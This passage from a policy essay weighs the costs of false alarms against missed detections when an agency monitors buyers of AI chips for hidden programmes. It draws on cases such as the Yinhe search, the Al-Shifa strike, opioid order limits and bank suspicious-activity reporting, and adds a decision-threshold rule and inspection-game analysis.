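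An agency that inspects only the buyers it already suspects can't learn how many hidden programmes it misses, so it also needs to inspect a random sample of the others, and that sample has to be large. In the example of 1,000 buyers, about 942 don't set off the alarm, and two of those have a hidden programme. If inspectors visit 100 of the 942, they will most likely find neither. But 100 clean inspections would also be unsurprising if the 942 included 26 hidden programmes, in which case the alarm would be detecting only 8 of 34, or 24 percent. After 500 clean inspections, there could plausibly be at most three hidden programmes among the 942, which would put the detection rate at 73 percent or higher. Five hundred visits to companies that have done nothing suspicious would be a heavy burden on an inspectorate.

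## What do false alarms cost, and when is an alarm worth acting on?

The harm from a false alarm can range from an afternoon a company spends looking for invoices to the loss of a country's largest medicine factory. Besides the accused buyer, it affects honest buyers, who have to pass the same checks, and investigators, who lose time they could have spent on real cases. But a missed programme can do far more harm than all of these together, so an agency can't simply wait until it is certain.

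### A ship and a factory

In July 1993 American intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, a State Department analyst, remembered the information as "solid gold", according to interview excerpts in van Heijst's *Spy vs Spy* (2018). It pointed to one container, which customs officers in Singapore found on the ship's manifest. American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe, which waited at sea for about three weeks before docking in Saudi Arabia. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. An inspection of the ship's 600 containers found no trace of the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

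The South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search* reports that the ship's owner, the Chinese state shipping line COSCO, claimed $12.93 million in damages. The disrupted voyage accounted for $2.93 million, and damage to COSCO's reputation accounted for the rest. The accusation plausibly hurt COSCO more than the delay did, although a claimant has reason to overstate damage to its reputation. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" and did not apologise.

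Some American officials still believed that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way, which COSCO said was impossible. According to the Stanford University News Service, sources told Hua Di, a Chinese arms-control scholar at Stanford, that somebody had intended to export the chemicals, but without the Chinese government's approval. If so, the agencies may have detected a real order that was never loaded onto the ship.

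Hua thought the United States should have warned China privately. American officials tried quiet diplomacy at first, but Tkacik recalls that they deliberately waited until the ship had left Chinese ports. The CIA feared that China would otherwise get rid of the evidence. An earlier warning might have stopped any real shipment with almost no harm done, but the Americans might never have learned whether there was one.

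The mistake also made later accusations less effective. Tkacik says China kept citing the Yinhe to dismiss other American claims. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried at the time that the episode would make everyone "super-cautious". A false alarm can therefore cause real cases to be missed years later.

The second accusation led to an attack. On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, US Navy ships fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The strike killed one person and injured eleven. In a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the US government said it was "confident" that the plant was involved in producing chemical weapons agents. The main physical evidence was a soil sample from near the plant that had tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical that can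 be used to make the nerve gas VX.

Officials had been less confident in private. The 9/11 Commission found that the White House's senior intelligence official had initially warned that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" and called its link to Osama bin Laden "rather uncertain". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, told the Commission that he had considered what might happen if the United States spared the plant and somebody used nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

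By 2004 no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although President Clinton and his senior advisers still defended it. The plant's owner had commissioned European laboratories to test samples from the ruins. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that they found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, which probably lasts for years. One laboratory also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and recovered less than 2 percent after five days. The Americans had reportedly analysed their sample a month after collecting it, so their positive result is hard to explain unless the soil was heavily contaminated or the sample was well preserved. The owner was paying for the tests, which is a reason for caution, but the US government released almost no details of its own.

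The plant's owners sought $50 million and got nothing. A claims court ruled that the target of a military strike has no right to compensation. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also refused to hear their defamation claim, because judges do not review a president's decision to use force. So no court tested the evidence against the plant. The owners say it had made more than half of the medicines used in Sudan. Werner Daum, then Germany's ambassador in Khartoum, later guessed that the loss of those medicines had killed tens of thousands of people.

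Neither accusation began with an excessive purchase, but both show what an agency risks when it takes severe action on a few pieces of apparently strong evidence. An agency that finds a surplus usually has no more evidence than that.

### Pharmacies that reach a secret limit

Federal rules require American drug wholesalers to report suspicious orders for opioids and other controlled drugs, including orders that are unusually large, unusually frequent or far from the customer's normal pattern. In 2017 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by the wholesaler Masters Pharmaceutical, that any one of these three features is enough to make an order suspicious. The wholesaler then has to refuse the order or investigate until it has good reason to think the drugs will not reach the illegal market.

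For years wholesalers missed or ignored some obvious cases. The Charleston Gazette-Mail found that a pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, had received nearly 9 million opioid pills in two years, or about 11,000 per resident per year. Even if the pharmacy served ten times as many people, that would be more than 1,000 pills per person per year.

In 2021 the three largest wholesalers agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle lawsuits over such sales, and accepted stricter monitoring. They now limit how much each pharmacy can order but are not allowed to tell the pharmacy its limit. In 2023 Bloomberg and the New York Times reported that these limits had kept pharmacies from filling legitimate prescriptions, including for the anxiety drug Xanax and the attention-deficit drug Adderall. The reports relied heavily on accounts from individual pharmacies, so they show that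 patients went without medicine but not how many.

The legal test contributes to false alarms because it compares a pharmacy's orders with its past orders and with those of other customers, but not with what its patients need. If a competitor closes and its 500 patients move to the pharmacy across the street, that pharmacy's orders will be larger, more frequent and out of pattern all at once.

The harm to patients can be serious. In a 2021 study of Americans on stable opioid doses, published in the medical journal JAMA, Agnoli and colleagues found 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal crises per 100 patients a year among those whose doctors reduced the dose, and 5.5 among those whose doctors did not. Doctors may have chosen riskier patients for the reductions, which would explain some of the difference. But a patient whose pharmacy runs out gets no gradual reduction.

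### Chips for Singapore

Singapore was the subject of a false alarm over AI chips in early 2025. Nvidia had attributed 18 percent of its annual revenue, about $23 billion, to Singapore. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the leaders of a congressional committee on China named Singapore as a possible route for smuggled chips and called for licensing requirements. But Nvidia had shipped less than 2 percent of its sales there. Multinational companies were paying their invoices through Singapore and having the chips delivered elsewhere.

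Anyone who compared the invoices with the shipments would have calculated an excess ratio of more than 9 for the whole country, but this would have been an accounting artefact. The suspicion of smuggling may have been partly right, but the 917 servers in Singapore's criminal cases would account for only a tiny part of $23 billion.

Checks cost money even when they end in approval. In fiscal year 2023 BIS took an average of 38 days to decide on an export licence and refused about 2 percent of some 38,000 applications. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications had stalled and that the backlog was the longest in more than thirty years. If chips lose their value evenly over five years, a month's delay costs the owner of a $100 million order about $1.7 million. BIS officially estimates that filling in an application takes 29.6 minutes, which can't leave much time to investigate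 the customer.

The licensing rules of November 2026 exempt American companies, so an honest Malaysian cloud company may now wait for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can install at once. If Malaysia comes to see the American checks as a trade barrier, the United States could lose evidence as well as goodwill, because only Malaysian officials can order a search of a Malaysian warehouse.

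### Reports that bury each other

Banks have to tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering. Dalla Pellegrina describes how, in Europe and the United States, these reports go to a national financial intelligence unit and useful ones go on to the courts. The American unit, FinCEN, received about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby, banks said law enforcement had followed up on about 4 percent of their reports. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in 2017 that about 10 percent of reports in its member states led to further investigation. Both figures probably understate the reports' usefulness, since a detective may search the files years later and find a name.

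Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains why banks report so many transactions. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. The bank can't fit everything it knows on a short form, so investigators can't easily tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering, and that the bank judges 90 percent of both laundering and legitimate transfers correctly. The bank finds 180 transfers suspicious, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are legitimate. The other 820 look ordinary, but 10 of them are laundering. If the bank reports only the 180, half of its reports will be right.

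Now suppose that a report costs the bank $100 to prepare, and the government discovers 5 percent of the laundering that banks don't report. The expected fine for not reporting an ordinary-looking transfer is

> 10/820 × 5% × the fine,

which exceeds $100 once the fine is above $164,000. Beyond that point, the bank saves money by reporting all 1,000 transfers. Only 10 percent of the reports will then be right, which is what the government knew before the bank told it anything.

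The government could avoid this with lower fines or by charging for reports. A $100 fee would double the cost of each report and raise the critical fine to $328,000. Takáts also concludes, surprisingly, that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government will investigate a more harmful crime harder, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to get caught, which makes the same fine a stronger threat.

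The evidence for Takáts's theory is mixed. American fines and reports both rose steeply from the late 1990s to 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. That fits the theory, but prosecutors may also have had other priorities after September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The two findings are compatible, because in Takáts's model moderate pressure improves reporting and only excessive pressure makes it worse.

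Chip sellers could end up in the same position as the banks. If the government punishes them for every diversion they miss but never for reporting or turning away an honest customer, they will have an incentive to treat every customer as suspect.

### What inspectors see

An inspection can harm an honest buyer by exposing its secrets. UNSCOM's inspectors in Iraq had to learn how Saddam Hussein's security services hid documents. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the report made that accusation harder for the next inspectors to deny.

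Fear of such losses can prevent an inspection system from being set up. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect the trade secrets of its drug companies. A data centre is at least as sensitive, because anyone who copies a trained AI model's files has the model.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the problem better. A state that receives a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see, provided it finds another way to answer their question. If the accuser has abused the procedure, the treaty's executive council can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection. Like Takáts's reporting fee, this gives states a reason not to make weak accusations.

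### What a miss costs

The decision to attack the Al-Shifa factory because of a soil sample makes more sense in light of an attack three years earlier, even though the factory was probably innocent. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had bought tonnes of chemicals through its own companies and made the nerve gas sarin. In November 1994 police found sarin residues in soil near one of its compounds, and the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun published the finding on 1 January 1995. Four months after the discovery, the police were still preparing a raid when cult members released sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

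Nobody can put a comparable figure on the harm from failing to detect a hidden AI programme, because there is no known case to learn from. Estimates range from a lost commercial advantage to a catastrophe, and how readily an official should act depends largely on which estimate they accept.

### A rule for action

Let *p* be the probability that a buyer has a hidden programme. C_false is the cost of acting against an honest buyer, and C_miss is the harm that follows if the buyer has a programme and the agency does nothing. The expected costs of error are

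> if the agency acts: (1 − p) × C_false
>
> if it does not act: p × C_miss.

Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means when

> p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If acting on a false alarm does as much harm as missing a hidden programme, the agency should act when a hidden programme is more likely than not. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the agency should act whenever the probability of a hidden programme is above 1 percent.

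The rule has to use the costs of a particular response. C_miss should include only the harm the response would prevent, since no response prevents all of it. Suppose a hidden programme would do $1 billion of harm. Asking the buyer for its records costs everyone involved $100,000 and has a 1% chance of stopping the programme, so it prevents $10 million of harm on average. Blacklisting would prevent half the harm, because the buyer already has many of its chips, but it would do $1.5 billion of damage to an honest company, its customers and its staff.

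| Response | C_false | C_miss | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for records | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |
| Blacklisting | $1.5 billion | $500 million | 75% |

In the earlier example of 1,000 buyers, an alarm meant a 14 percent chance of a hidden programme. That is ample reason to ask for records but far too little to justify blacklisting. Using force would normally require an even higher probability, because it kills people and is irreversible.

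These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. At 14 percent, blacklisting is worthwhile if it would prevent more than about $9 billion of harm. Two officials who agree on the evidence and the rule can therefore still disagree about what to do. In Berger's thought about the subway, a huge C_miss similarly made up for a doubtful *p*.

Without a limit, that argument justifies too much. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should act whenever the chance of a hidden programme is above 0.1 percent. One in a hundred of the 1,000 buyers hides a programme, so every buyer is above that threshold before any alarm has gone off, and by that reasoning the agency should blacklist them all. The mistake is to compare a severe response only with doing nothing. Berger's alternatives included collecting more soil. Before the invasion of Iraq, inspectors were already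 in the country and could check whether the aluminium tubes were for rockets.

Suppose the agency asks all 58 flagged buyers for their records. From these it clears 45 of the 50 honest buyers and wrongly clears one of the 8 with hidden programmes. Of the 12 buyers left, 7 (58 percent) have a programme. Inspectors visit those 12 and clear 4 of the 5 honest ones. Of the 8 remaining suspects, 7 (88 percent) have a programme, which is enough for blacklisting. At $100,000 a request and $2 million an inspection, the checks cost about $30 million. Blacklisting all 58 at the start would have done $75 billion of damage to honest buyers. Most false alarms can be settled with a records request alone. For example, an audit could answer the rumours about Homeland Security's ammunition.

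### Buyers who know the rule

The calculation so far treats *p* as fixed, but a buyer can decide whether to cheat based on how likely the agency is to inspect. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir survey the mathematics of this problem in *Inspection Games* (2002), a chapter in a handbook of game theory.

In a simple version, the buyer chooses whether to cheat and the agency chooses whether to inspect, and an inspection always catches a cheat. Suppose that cheating is worth $100 million to the buyer if it succeeds and costs it $400 million if it fails. If the agency inspects with probability *q*, cheating pays when

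> (1 − q) × 100 > q × 400,

which is when *q* is below 20 percent.

As before, the agency should inspect if the probability of cheating is above C_false / (C_false + C_miss), where C_false is now the cost of inspecting an honest buyer. If buyers never cheated, the agency would stop inspecting, and they would start to cheat. If they always cheated, the agency would always inspect, and they would stop. In the only stable outcome, buyers cheat with a probability equal to the agency's threshold, and the agency inspects 20 percent of the time.

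In this game, a heavier penalty lets the agency inspect less often but doesn't reduce cheating, because the threshold depends only on the agency's costs. Cheaper inspections do reduce cheating. If inspecting an honest buyer costs $2 million and missing a cheat costs $98 million, buyers will cheat 2 percent of the time. Halving the cost of inspection cuts this to about 1 percent.

The agency can do better if it announces its plan first and sticks to it. If it promises to inspect 21 percent of buyers at random, a buyer who cares only about money won't cheat. The promise has to be credible, because the agency will be spending money to inspect buyers it expects to be honest. If an inspection catches a cheater only half the time, the agency must inspect more than 40 percent of buyers. A government that values a secret weapon at $4 billion and would lose only $400 million if caught will cheat unless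 the chance of detection is above 91 percent.

A quantity limit is easier to evade once it is announced. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so launderers split their money into smaller deposits. Congress made splitting a crime, and regulators also required banks to report anything "suspicious", a deliberately vague standard that, as Takáts notes, leaves launderers without a simple rule to evade. A chip rule would invite the same kind of splitting. If officials check only orders of 1,000 chips or more, a buyer who wants 9,000 can place ten orders of 900 and avoid every check.

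Keeping the limit secret makes it harder to split orders to stay under it, but also hurts honest buyers, as the pharmacies found. A better method is to publish how officials calculate need, add up all orders for the same end user, and check some small orders at random. If each order has a 20 percent chance of a check, a buyer who splits 9,000 chips into ten orders has an 89 percent chance of facing at least one, so splitting makes detection more likely. The agency still has to recognise that the ten company names belong to one buyer, so a random check is useful only if it looks into who owns the company.

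### Does checking first give the buyer time?

An agency that begins by writing to the buyer reveals its suspicion, and the buyer can then move the chips, forge the records or finish the project. The CIA feared this in the case of the Yinhe, and Aum Shinrikyo used the weeks after the newspaper report to hide its sarin work. A government that wants to avoid a confrontation can also keep asking for documents for years and describe the delay as caution.

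The risk is real, but it justifies improving the first steps rather than starting with blacklisting. An agency can check customs data, electricity use and suppliers' records before the buyer learns of its suspicion. When it writes to the buyer, it can hold further deliveries until it has an answer. Holding deliveries on a $100 million order costs an honest buyer about $1.7 million a month, a thousandth of what blacklisting would cost in the example above.

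The agency can also estimate what the delay costs. Suppose a month of checks would let a guilty buyer do 5 percent of the $500 million of harm that blacklisting could prevent. At a 14 percent chance of guilt, the expected loss from waiting is $3.5 million, compared with about $1.3 billion in expected damage from blacklisting an honest buyer at once. On these numbers the agency should clearly wait, but not if the harm were both enormous and likely to happen within the month. The police in Japan had found sarin near the compound of a group that could use it at any time, so they had good reason to skip the letter.

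Deadlines are the best protection against endless delay. Before writing to the buyer, the agency should decide how long to wait for an answer and what to do if none comes. How much suspicion silence raises should depend on how likely an honest buyer would be to answer, and some honest buyers will refuse to protect their customers' secrets. If the agency offers to send an inspector whom both sides trust, the buyer can no longer use confidentiality as an excuse. A buyer who also refuses that offer gives the agency a much better reason to take the next step.
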